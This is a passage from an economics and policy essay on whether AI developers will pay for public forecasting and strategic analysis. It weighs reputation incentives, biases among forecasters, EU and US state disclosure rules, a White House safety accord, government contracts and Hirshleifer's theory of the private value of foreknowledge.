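The agenda also briefly covers the incentive argument. Anthropic notes that fields such as drug discovery, which benefit many people who don't pay for them, receive less investment than they deserve, and that "Markets steer the direction of model improvement according to private return." The company asks whether developers could make models better at such work anyway. The passage is about science, but the reasoning applies at least as well to policy forecasts.

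Of the Institute's publications, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark, comes closest to the slowdown forecast. They released internal figures that outsiders could not have collected. For example, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. They also described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research under human direction, or AI systems design their own successors. They thought a stall was unlikely and that, on present evidence, the second future was the most likely.

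Favaro and Clark also wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that they expected Anthropic to do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They explained that this would be hard to arrange because companies can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. The Institute promised to work with others on verification.

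This is useful strategic analysis, and publishing it was not obviously in Anthropic's commercial interest. But it lacks the parts of the slowdown forecast that an official would most need. Favaro and Clark gave no probability that any government would sign or comply, and did not compare different lengths of delay. A few of their predictions are easy to check, including one that Claude's code would be better than human code within a year.

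The economists have come closer to numerical forecasting. They modelled American jobs, wages and growth in 2030 for Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. Readers enter their own expectations about how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it, and see the economy that would result. If AI raises growth to no more than about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range. If growth is faster than anything in economic history, society becomes much richer but knowledge workers face worse pay and job prospects. The model doesn't estimate how likely each assumption about AI is, so legislators have to judge that themselves.

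The Institute's other work includes the September measurements of how Anthropic uses its computing. Alongside them, Anthropic announced plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so they could check such figures. These checks would make the figures more credible to a sceptical official.

The Institute is small compared with the company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The Institute's original 30 people would be 0.6 percent of that staff, or 1.1 percent if the Institute had already doubled in size. Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 came to at least $1.2 million a year per employee. At that rate, 30 people would cost about $36 million a year, roughly 0.1 percent of the company's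 revenue over the previous 12 months.

Even $36 million would be a lot for a think tank, but concern for reputation doesn't account for all of it. The three teams existed before the Institute, and some of their work is testing that Anthropic needs for its own products. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team that studies how people use AI also uses its findings to improve Claude. That gives Anthropic another reason to fund the research, but it also favours questions whose answers improve Claude.

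### What other developers give away

OpenAI's economists have studied how people use ChatGPT, and its researchers built GDPval, a test of how well models do tasks from 44 occupations. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI predicted that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It also asked whether the field should slow down as AI systems get closer to improving themselves. Economists who left the company have accused it of holding back unwelcome findings, which it denies.

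Google DeepMind's best-known public forecasts are of the weather. In June 2025, it and Google Research opened Weather Lab, a website that shows experimental forecasts of tropical cyclones up to 15 days ahead. The model generates 50 possible versions of each storm, and its developers tested it with the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind also published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long analysis of how very capable AI systems could do severe harm and how developers might prevent it.

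Microsoft has also released a weather model, Aurora. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimates what share of people in each country use AI. Before the 2024 American election, the company's Threat Analysis Center published reports on Russian, Iranian and Chinese attempts to influence voters. Those reports are the kind of strategic analysis governments want, and they advertise Microsoft, which sells security software.

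Meta has shared population maps and other data with aid organisations. In 2020 the company, then called Facebook, released forecasts of COVID-19 cases by American county and an app for making predictions about current events. But in August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading. The New York Times had reported in 2021 that executives disliked the news stories based on its data. Meta offered a replacement but restricted it mainly to academic and non-profit researchers.

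All five companies give away some analysis, which would be hard to explain if they captured none of its value. Most of these examples either measure how people use AI or forecast something other than policy, such as storms. Analysis of what governments should do about AI is rarer and usually appears in essays that give no probabilities.

### Why banks and reinsurers publish forecasts

Financial companies have given forecasts away for decades. Banks publish predictions of growth and interest rates. Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, has published its research series *sigma*, which includes estimates of what disasters cost, since 1968. Its competitor Munich Re warned about the possible effects of a warming climate in 1973.

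These companies need most of the analysis anyway. A bank needs a view on interest rates to price a loan, and a reinsurer needs to estimate how often hurricanes strike to price hurricane cover. Publishing a summary costs little more, and the companies can keep their detailed models private. The summary also helps to sell the main product. When Swiss Re reports that insurance covered only part of the damage from floods, it draws attention to losses it could help insure. If a city reads the report and builds a sea wall, the reinsurer may also pay fewer claims.

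Goldman Sachs was one of the most successful at getting this kind of publicity. Its economist Jim O'Neill coined the term BRIC in 2001 for Brazil, Russia, India and China. In 2003 the bank published *Dreaming with BRICs*, which projected that their combined economies could overtake those of six leading rich countries in less than 40 years. The bank became closely associated with the idea and opened an investment fund based on it. In 2015, after the fund had lost most of its assets, Goldman merged it into a broader one. The projection may still prove right, since the 40 years are not over, but the bank got its publicity within months.

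Banks used to include research on companies in the price investors paid for trading. From January 2018, European rules known as MiFID II required investment firms to pay for research separately. In "Should Information Be Sold Separately?" (2021), Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota found that fewer analysts then covered each European company, but the remaining analysts' forecasts became more accurate. Bundling had therefore paid for more research than investors would buy on its own, some of it not very good. If public analysis depends on sales of Claude or ChatGPT, readers might likewise get plenty of it but couldn't assume it was good.

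Much of this applies to AI developers. They already have data on how people use their models, and a study of which jobs use AI most also helps show who might buy it. But a developer that warns about AI invites regulation of its own product, whereas a reinsurer that warns about hurricanes didn't create the danger and can sell more insurance when people fear it. The developer's warning may also impress customers, since a model powerful enough to be dangerous is presumably useful too, but a general warning is more likely to do this than a precise estimate that a particular product will fail.

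Publishing also doesn't slow a reinsurer down, because its economists don't use equipment that it needs to beat a rival. For a developer, the race premium applies to every GPU-hour of simulation. The comparison therefore supports the reputation case most strongly for summaries of existing data that take few resources to produce, and least for the slowdown forecast, which would need new research, weeks of computing time and conclusions about the developer's own industry.

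### Being noticed and being right

Reputation may also reward forecasters for something other than accuracy. In "Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts" (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modelled forecasters whose employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for publicity. Some readers follow a forecaster's record for years, but others notice only who was right most recently, so a single success can bring in customers.

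Suppose 100 forecasters all believe there is a 60 percent chance of slow growth next year, a 30 percent chance of fast growth and a 10 percent chance of recession. If they cared only about being right, they would all predict slow growth. Suppose instead that they care only about press attention, which is split equally among those who turn out to be right. If everybody predicts slow growth, each gets a hundredth of the attention 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who is alone in predicting a recession gets all of the attention 10 percent of the time, which is nearly 17 times as much on average. Forecasters will keep switching until 60 predict slow growth, 30 fast growth and 10 a recession, because then nobody can gain by changing. They all have the same information but publish different forecasts, and 40 of them publish one they think will probably be wrong.

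Laster and colleagues tested the idea on two decades of forecasts of American growth from the Blue Chip survey, which prints forecasters' names. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from the average forecast, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closer to it. This doesn't prove that independent forecasters exaggerate, since they might also use more unusual methods. But Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang's "Predicting the Next Big Thing" (2010) found a related problem in forecasts collected by the Wall Street Journal. The economists who were best at predicting extreme events had worse records overall, because they also predicted many extreme events that never happened.

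A wish to seem well informed can instead push forecasters toward the consensus, as Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen explained in "The Strategy of Professional Forecasting" (2006). Suppose everyone expects growth of 2 percent, and a forecaster has private evidence that points to 4 percent. If the forecaster gives the two equal weight, the honest forecast is 3. Readers who trust the forecaster will infer that the evidence pointed to 4, and will later judge its quality by how close growth came to 4. But the forecaster expects growth of 3, so would rather have readers believe that the evidence pointed to 3, and can make them believe it by announcing 2.5.

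Readers eventually learn to allow for this, so in equilibrium forecasts are no longer biased on average. They are vague, however, because readers can no longer infer exactly what the forecaster knows. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters exaggerate their differences, much as Laster and colleagues predict, if they instead compete in a contest that only the most accurate one wins. Their paper is theoretical, but Owen Lamont's "Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters" (2002) suggests that both effects occur in practice. Forecasters in his data made bolder and less accurate predictions as they became older and better established, which fits the idea that younger ones had stayed close to the consensus to protect their reputations.

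A frontier developer may feel both pressures with different audiences. Clark told Hayden Field that he expected powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027, a bold prediction that would bring great credit if it came true. His company, Anthropic, sounded much more ordinary when writing for investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". Lawyers have good reasons to write prospectuses cautiously, but an official who read only the prospectus would get a very different idea of what Anthropic expects than one who read only Clark's prediction.

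The bias matters more with AI developers than with economists because there are so few developers. In the earlier example, a reader can recover the true probabilities from all 100 forecasters' predictions, but couldn't do so with forecasts from only four developers. A developer could reduce the problem by publishing probabilities instead of single predictions, and by regularly scoring its old forecasts in public, including the bad ones.

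### Which subjects a good name favours

If developers publish analysis to improve their reputations, they will choose subjects that interest many people, that they have unique data on, and that are unlikely to produce findings that hurt sales. AI's effect on jobs fits well, which may be why so many developers study it. Cyclone forecasting fits even better, because a developer can prove its skill within two weeks and AI regulators have no reason to object.

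Press coverage of the Institute suggests what gets noticed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) singled out the fire drill, remarking that companies don't plan such drills for problems they think are decades away. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* was about AI building itself and the call for an option to halt development. The question of who would decide when a pause ends makes a poor headline, though a treaty could fail over it.

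Success stories also attract attention. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, and promised a public account every year. Her examples include the World Health Organization's Africa office, which used Claude to cut the time needed for a report on an Ebola outbreak from as much as a day to under an hour. This is real help with public analysis, and the kind a company likes to describe, since the benefit is easy to see and Claude gets some of the credit.

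Developers would be more likely to neglect dull but important subjects, such as how a tax on data centres would affect electricity bills. They would also have little reason to work on problems unrelated to AI. The Institute's agenda covers the effects of AI, so Shulman's example of advising local officials in a pandemic would fall outside it. A developer would also gain little credit for finding that a popular proposal makes no difference, or for preventing a mistake that the public never hears about.

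The slowdown forecast falls in between. Anthropic would rather publish a forecast that a slowdown agreement would hold than a forecast that the agreement would collapse. But publishing the unwelcome forecast would do more for its reputation for honesty, because readers would know the company had wanted the other answer. It would earn that reputation slowly, though, and only among readers who pay close attention.

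### Whether reputation survives a tighter race

Supporters of this view can argue that reputation matters more when developers are closely matched. If two models are equally good, a customer may choose the company it trusts. A developer that keeps publishing when doing so requires sacrifice also gives better evidence of its values than one that publishes only when it is easy.

The opposing argument is that reputation is an investment, and a race shortens the time in which it can pay off. Suppose a reputation for honest analysis brings in $100 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that reputation is worth 100/0.1, or $1 billion. If the race could end at any time, with an average of two years to go, and the reputation would be worthless afterwards, its value falls to 100/(0.1 + 0.5), or about $167 million. A developer that shares Clark's view of how soon powerful AI will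 arrive should expect a short race. But reputation might instead become more valuable after the race, if governments then had to decide which company to trust with very powerful systems.

Anthropic's behaviour so far partly supports each side. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to rivals unless AI took over AI research. A month later Amodei offered the six-week training delay, a larger sacrifice than public analysis would require. But Clark told NPR that slowing AI is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026). If he is right, a developer's good intentions may not last unless its rivals share them.

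The Institute's computing budget could help settle the matter. According to Hayden Field, Clark said that, apart from the main training of frontier models, Anthropic allocates its computing each week according to "what seems most important", with no fixed share for the Institute. He expected no conflicts. Anthropic's records could therefore show whether the Institute's share falls in the weeks after a rival releases a better model.

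Outsiders would need a way to see those records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes audited reports much like those that Larsen and Dean want. Its example categories are AI research, safety research and serving outside customers, so developers would have to add one for public analysis. If public analysis kept its share of compute through several strong releases by rivals, and the developer kept publishing findings that hurt its own interests, reputation and mission would be sustaining the work as their defenders expect. If the share fell after each release and recovered only when the developer was comfortably ahead, developers would be funding public analysis only when they could afford it, and governments would be least likely to get it when the race was closest.

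## The case that regulators and governments will demand it or buy it

Governments can legally require AI developers to produce an analysis, or pay one of them to do it, even if no developer feels secure enough to do it voluntarily. Drug companies test new medicines because they can't sell them otherwise, and the American military has paid outside researchers for forecasts and war games since the 1940s. If public analysis of AI is as valuable as it seems, governments have good reason to require it or pay for it too.

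### Hiring one developer or obliging all of them

A contract provides the revenue that a published forecast can't earn, but the developer still loses ground to its rivals while it does the work. In the earlier example, the best amount of public analysis cost $100 million and was worth $200 million. Suppose a government hires one developer to do all of it, and that developer has a capture share of 10 percent and a race premium of 1. The developer treats the work as costing $200 million and expects $20 million of the benefit for itself, so it will want a fee of about $180 million. The analysis is worth the same amount to everyone else, so even a government that cared equally about the whole world would gain nothing by paying. It would do better to order less. The developer would do $25 million of work for about $40 million, and that work would be worth $90 million to everyone else.

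A law could remove the race premium by making each of the three leading developers give up a third of the resources needed for the full analysis, which would then cost only $100 million again. This works only if the law covers every serious rival, including foreign ones.

But most laws make each company write its own report. Three developers that each did the whole study would spend $300 million in total, and the second and third versions would add much less than the first. So a duty to do public analysis would work best if companies could do it together.

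### The European code's timeline estimates

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. A code of practice supplies the details, and the European Commission describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta refused, but must still comply and show this in some other way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's obligations for these models, which apply to anyone who sells one in the EU.

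The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), includes a forecasting requirement. Each company must divide a risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its models have not reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. For example, a company whose best model can help a trained biologist make a known virus might have to estimate when a later model could help someone with no training.

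The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It may also use forecasts it makes with other developers, which could save several companies from doing the same study.

These estimates would help with the slowdown forecast and the dispute over Amodei's 14-day wait, because few people outside the companies have good evidence on how soon dangerous models will arrive.

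The chapter also requires companies to write scenarios for each risk and estimate its probability and severity. Before releasing a model, they must tell regulators how they plan to develop it over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. But they can do much of this in a few words, since they may give the probability as "unlikely" and the severity as "high". Forecasting general trends, such as growth in computing, is only one of several suggested ways to gather information, alongside web searches and interviews.

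The estimates go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It gets an unredacted copy of the company's safety framework, which contains the timelines, and a report on each model before the model goes on the market. EU law protects commercial secrets in both documents.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says the transparency requirement is to publish summaries of the frameworks and model reports. Companies may leave out sensitive commercial information, which could include the expected dates. EU officials may therefore read forecasts that US legislators and the public never see.

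### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes the results of their risk assessments.

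These reports are public, whereas the EU's AI Act requires disclosure to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. But a developer that already publishes the information in a system card, the document that usually accompanies a new model, does not have to write anything more. For such developers, the California law mainly makes an existing practice mandatory. That could still matter in a tighter race, when a developer might otherwise stop publishing.

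A model can also be dangerous before its release, while the company uses it for research. Large developers must therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months or on another schedule, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Companies submit these summaries confidentially, and the state's public records law does not cover them, according to Plural Policy's digest.

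The duty applies to "any assessment", so a company that makes fewer assessments has less to send. The published framework limits this problem, because outsiders can compare what a company promised to assess with what it later reports on its public models. They can't make that comparison for internal use, because only the state sees the summaries.

The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A hundred accidents that each killed ten people would not count, nor would a long fall in wages or the collapse of a treaty.

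Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The public will be able to read the frameworks and reports. Developers will also report safety incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

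A company that complies with SB 53 will therefore have little new analysis to do for New York. The most promising difference is that the new office can write rules, so it could later ask for more detailed risk estimates without a new law, though it probably couldn't use that power to demand forecasts on subjects such as Chinese policy.

Both state laws may also be short-lived, because a White House proposal would override state laws on AI. The proposal had not been enacted when AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarised it in July.

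### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's current term for AI). It commits the companies to four layers of safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they break into outside systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes any problems.

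The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text, and nothing in that text calls for forecasting or strategic analysis. The companies must check how their models behave now, but they don't have to estimate what the models will do in a year or work out what governments should do about it. The auditors report to a board committee, which has no obligation to publish anything.

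The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They could use those meetings to forecast capabilities together, since they can hardly plan standards for future models without a forecast. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. The accord mentions that its measures might eventually become law, but even if Congress copied the four layers into law, no company would have to produce the slowdown forecast.

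The federal government also reviews frontier models under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of June 2. In August the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to release it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics worried officials were quietly deciding who would get a head start. A month later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sent Trump a letter urging him to publish the framework. The government is demanding information from developers, but the public can't see what it asks them.

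### What governments buy

Governments already spend a lot on AI for planning and intelligence. In June 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for military operations and office work, initially committing about $2 million. A month later it announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic had just released versions of Claude for national security agencies and listed strategic planning, intelligence analysis and threat assessment among their possible uses.

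Some of the largest purchases go through partners. Palantir, a data company, runs the Maven Smart System, which helps the American military combine satellite images with other intelligence. In May 2025 the Department of Defense raised the ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion. In November 2024 Palantir had agreed with Anthropic and Amazon to offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

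A project called Thunderforge comes closest to the scenario tool that Forethought described. In March 2025 the department's Defense Innovation Unit hired Scale AI to build planning software for American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific, working with Microsoft and the weapons company Anduril. The software would use AI agents to help officers draft plans and simulations to test them. CNBC reported that the deal was worth millions of dollars, but the government did not announce an exact price.

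These sums are far larger than the cost of a forecast. A race premium of 2.5 raised the effective cost of the $5 million slowdown forecast to $17.5 million, and $200 million would pay for 11 forecasts at that price. A large country might gain much more than $17.5 million from negotiating a better agreement, so it could sensibly pay for the forecast by itself, even though other countries would benefit too. The main obstacle is therefore finding an official who wants the answer and is willing to let others read it, rather than finding the money.

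The public can read the ceilings and stated purposes of these military agreements, but not the plans and assessments that the systems help produce. This secrecy is reasonable, because a war plan is much less useful once the enemy has read it. A government that bought the slowdown forecast before a negotiation would also want to hide its estimate of how long China would comply, because that would reveal how much the government was prepared to concede. The forecast might still help the public by leading to a better treaty, but outsiders could not check the forecast, and a second government that wanted the same analysis would have to buy it separately.

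Agencies can also buy access to a model and do the analysis themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to American federal agencies for $1 each for a year. This is one way around the problem of selling a forecast, because a ministry with its own account can ask about a treaty without telling the developer what it plans to do. However, the ministry gets no help from the developer's experts and has to judge the answers itself. OpenAI presumably set the price at $1 in the hope of later sales, and it may not offer the computing time for hundreds of simulations as cheaply.

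A government customer can also make a developer more cautious about what it publishes. In early 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Although that dispute was not about a forecast, it gives a developer with a $200 million government agreement another reason not to publish evidence that one of the government's favourite policies will fail.

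Governments sometimes pay for analysis that everybody can read. The British government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, and the British Crown owns the copyright and lets anyone reuse the report under licence. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, which probably makes the report more credible than one a ministry could edit. The report explains much about the risks but makes no specific policy recommendations, so it would give a legislator little help in choosing between a 60-day and a 90-day wait. Its writers also relied largely on what AI companies chose to disclose.

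Governments could also use their spending to enforce duties. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework with a "procurement gate", which would link government purchases to safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) includes the objection that this gate, like the outside audits and comparable reports in the same proposal, depends on earlier steps that OpenAI did not spell out. A gate that required sellers to publish analysis would face a similar problem, because an agency would first have to decide what counts as a good forecast. The agency would also struggle to reject the best model on the market just because the seller had published a weak analysis of treaties.

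### Why a required forecast may be a poor one

Requiring a company by law to write a forecast is much easier than making the forecast useful. Since 1970 American federal agencies have had to predict the environmental effects of major projects such as dams and highways. Paul Culhane's "The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements" (1987) compared 239 of these predictions, from 29 environmental impact statements, with what happened. Few were clearly wrong, largely because so many were vague.

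The European timeline estimates could also be too vague to be useful. The code doesn't limit how wide a range of dates may be, so a company could write that it expects to reach the next tier in "six months to four years" and add a paragraph about uncertainty. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, has released a free template for the frameworks, with example wording and a section for the timelines. It will save small developers time, but a company that wants to do the minimum can use it too.

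Companies may also understate risks when they report to regulators. "The Limits of Model-Based Regulation" (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examined German banks after regulators let them use their own models of loan risk to calculate how much capital they needed. It found that the banks systematically understated the risk, and that those with the most to gain did so more. AI developers have a similar incentive. If a developer reports that its next model will probably reach a dangerous tier within three months, the AI Office will ask whether its safeguards are ready, but if it reports two years, the office may turn to another company first.

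The office can't easily object, because the developer holds the best evidence about an unreleased model. But it can check old estimates. Companies must normally review their frameworks at least once a year and list any changes, so the office will gradually collect a record of what each company expected and when it reached each tier. If the office scored those estimates and published the results, even just as averages, vague or slanted forecasts would become more embarrassing.

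Bank regulation also offers a better model. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has regularly tested large American banks against an imaginary recession and published how much each would lose. The Fed writes the scenario, collects data from the banks and runs its own models, so a bank can't choose a mild scenario or judge its own performance.

A regulator could do something similar for the slowdown forecast. It could ask every developer how much a 60-day or a 90-day wait would delay its next model, combine the answers with its own analysis of what governments would do, and publish the result without revealing any one company's plans. Developers would lose little computing time, and none would fall behind the others. But the regulator would need staff who understood frontier research well enough to notice an implausible answer, and it would have to do the hardest part of the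 forecast itself.

None of the duties in force by late 2026 works like this. They cover risks from a company's own models and rarely address questions about society as a whole. The European and Californian rules would give officials an estimate of when dangerous capabilities will arrive and some evidence about the risks of using new models internally. But no one has to estimate whether China would sign an agreement, how much ground outsiders would gain, or how long a wait would do the most good.

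### What narrow duties might build

Supporters of these laws can reply that the first reports matter less than the people who learn to write them. To estimate when its models will reach a tier, a developer has to hire a forecaster, keep records of past progress and follow what rivals are doing, all of which would also help with the slowdown forecast. Suppose that forecast costs $5 million, including $2 million for these preparations, and the developer expects to gain $4 million from publishing it. The developer would refuse to pay $5 million, but if a law had already made it spend the $2 million, it would voluntarily pay the other $3 million.

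Methods can also spread between companies and countries. METR's template is in the public domain, and New York copied much of California's law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the European safety chapter might influence what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. If so, adding a few broader questions to an existing report would be easier than creating a new duty.

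The work would carry over to some questions more than others. A biologist who tests whether a model can help make a virus has no special knowledge of Chinese politics. Writing scenarios and estimating probabilities are more general skills, but staff who produce documents for regulators may learn mainly how to satisfy lawyers.

The developer also decides what the staff who write the required reports do with the rest of their time. Legislators might like them to study a treaty, but the company's managers will probably give their own questions priority, because they also need to know when the next model will be ready and how governments will respond to it.

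## The case that developers need the analysis for themselves

Managers who put their own questions first may still pay for much of the analysis the public needs. A developer already relies on a forecast when it orders chips years ahead or designs a product around an ability its models don't have yet. If it is betting billions of dollars on that forecast, it has good reason to spend a few million checking it.

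Suppose a developer is about to order chips and sees a 20 percent chance that governments will limit training. If it orders and the limit comes, it loses $5 billion on chips it can't use. If it doesn't order and no limit comes, it misses $2 billion of profit. The expected loss is $1 billion from ordering and $1.6 billion from not ordering, so the developer would order.

Now suppose the developer can run the slowdown forecast first. There is a 30 percent chance that the forecast will raise the developer's estimate of the chance of a slowdown to 50 percent, and otherwise the estimate will fall to about 7 percent. If the estimate rises, the developer will cancel the order, which cuts its expected loss from $2.5 billion to $1 billion. The forecast is therefore worth 30 percent of $1.5 billion, or $450 million, to the developer alone. The developer would run it even with a high race premium.

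The public could then benefit by reading the results, or by using the forecasting tools that the developer built to get them.

### Why companies pay for research that others can use

In "Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?" (1990), the economist Nathan Rosenberg gave as one reason that companies often do it without setting out to, when work on a practical problem leads to a general finding. In the early 1930s, for example, Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories was looking for the source of static on transatlantic radio-telephone calls and discovered radio waves from the Milky Way. Similarly, an AI developer that only wants to know when to order chips might end up with a good account of why technology treaties fail.

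Rosenberg also thought a company needs its own researchers to judge what other people are finding. He compared basic research to a ticket to an information network, because scientists share more with people who have something to offer in return.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal modeled the first of these points in "Innovation and Learning" (1989). In their model, a company's useful knowledge is z = M + γ(θR + T), where M is its own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from universities and other outside sources. The company can absorb a fraction γ of what leaks from rivals and what comes from other outside sources, and γ rises with M. A company that does no research may therefore learn very little from everyone else's.

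As a hypothetical example, suppose outside analysis of AI policy would be worth $20 million a year to a developer that could use all of it. Without specialist staff, the developer uses only 10 percent, worth $2 million. A team costing $3 million would raise that to 40 percent, worth $8 million, so the team would pay for itself even if it produced no forecasts of its own. If outsiders did twice as much work, the team would add $12 million instead of $6 million. More outside work therefore gives the developer more reason to hire a team, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma other people's work is a reason to do nothing.

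Both arguments are better at explaining why a company does research than why it publishes. A team can read others' forecasts without releasing its own, and it can trade findings with a few outsiders in confidence. Spillovers to rivals still discourage research, as Arora and colleagues found, and a model can't show in advance whether this effect will outweigh the benefits to the company.

### Signs that developers want foresight

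The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which earns most of its money from organisations that want forecasts to guide their decisions, says it has worked with frontier AI developers. A staff member said they could not discuss the specifics. Such confidentiality is normal for a consultant, but it leaves the public no better informed.

Developers also forecast their own models' performance. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and the pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Developers have an obvious reason to want this forecast before they spend a fortune on a training run.

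Anthropic also tracks how quickly its models improve. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company introduced its version of the index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. The method jointly estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model, so it can compare models that were given different tests. When Anthropic later evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line through eight earlier models, which had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, roughly five months ahead of the trend.

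This is good evidence that developers want to know how fast AI is improving, but weak evidence that they put as much effort into forecasting treaties or wages.

The public can also benefit from a forecast it never sees, if the forecast improves the developer's decisions. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden argued that most of the risk of AI seizing power comes from "unforced errors", because almost nobody powerful wants that outcome but many people underestimate the danger. If people had reasonable beliefs about the risk, his estimate of its probability would fall by more than half. A developer would help everybody by delaying its next model if it privately learned the model was dangerous. But if its rivals didn't know the reason for the delay, they might overtake it.

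### When a forecast moves money without creating any

Some private foresight has almost no value to society. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) distinguished foreknowledge, which is early information about something that time will reveal anyway, from discovery, which finds something that would otherwise stay hidden. He showed that people can profit from foreknowledge even when society gains nothing from it.

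Suppose a supplier will have 10,000 chips next year and is selling them in advance for $30,000 each. A developer correctly forecasts that a new export rule will raise the price to $40,000, and buys all 10,000. The developer gains $100 million, but the supply of chips doesn't grow. The supplier loses the same amount, because it could have waited and charged the higher price.

The developer would have paid up to $100 million for that forecast. If everyone had received it at once, the price would have risen immediately and nobody could have profited by buying first. Hirshleifer concluded that a community should pay nothing to learn the future all together in a case like this, where people can trade but can't change what they produce.

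Competition adds to the waste. Suppose two developers each spend $40 million for an even chance of getting the forecast first, and the winner takes $100 million from the supplier. Each expects to come out $10 million ahead, but the $80 million they spend together only determines which of them gets the supplier's money.

Hirshleifer recognised that foreknowledge has social value when somebody can use it to change what is produced. If an early warning let the supplier make 1,000 more chips for $25,000 each, and buyers valued them at $40,000 each, the forecast would create $15 million of value. But the developer would still gain about $100 million by keeping it secret.

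Hirshleifer used this reasoning to question Arrow's conclusion that markets underpay for invention. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, could in principle have profited by buying cotton land before he announced the machine. Similarly, a developer could order chips before it published a forecast that chips would become scarce. It might even want to publish the forecast, though only after it had finished buying, because the news would raise the value of its chips.

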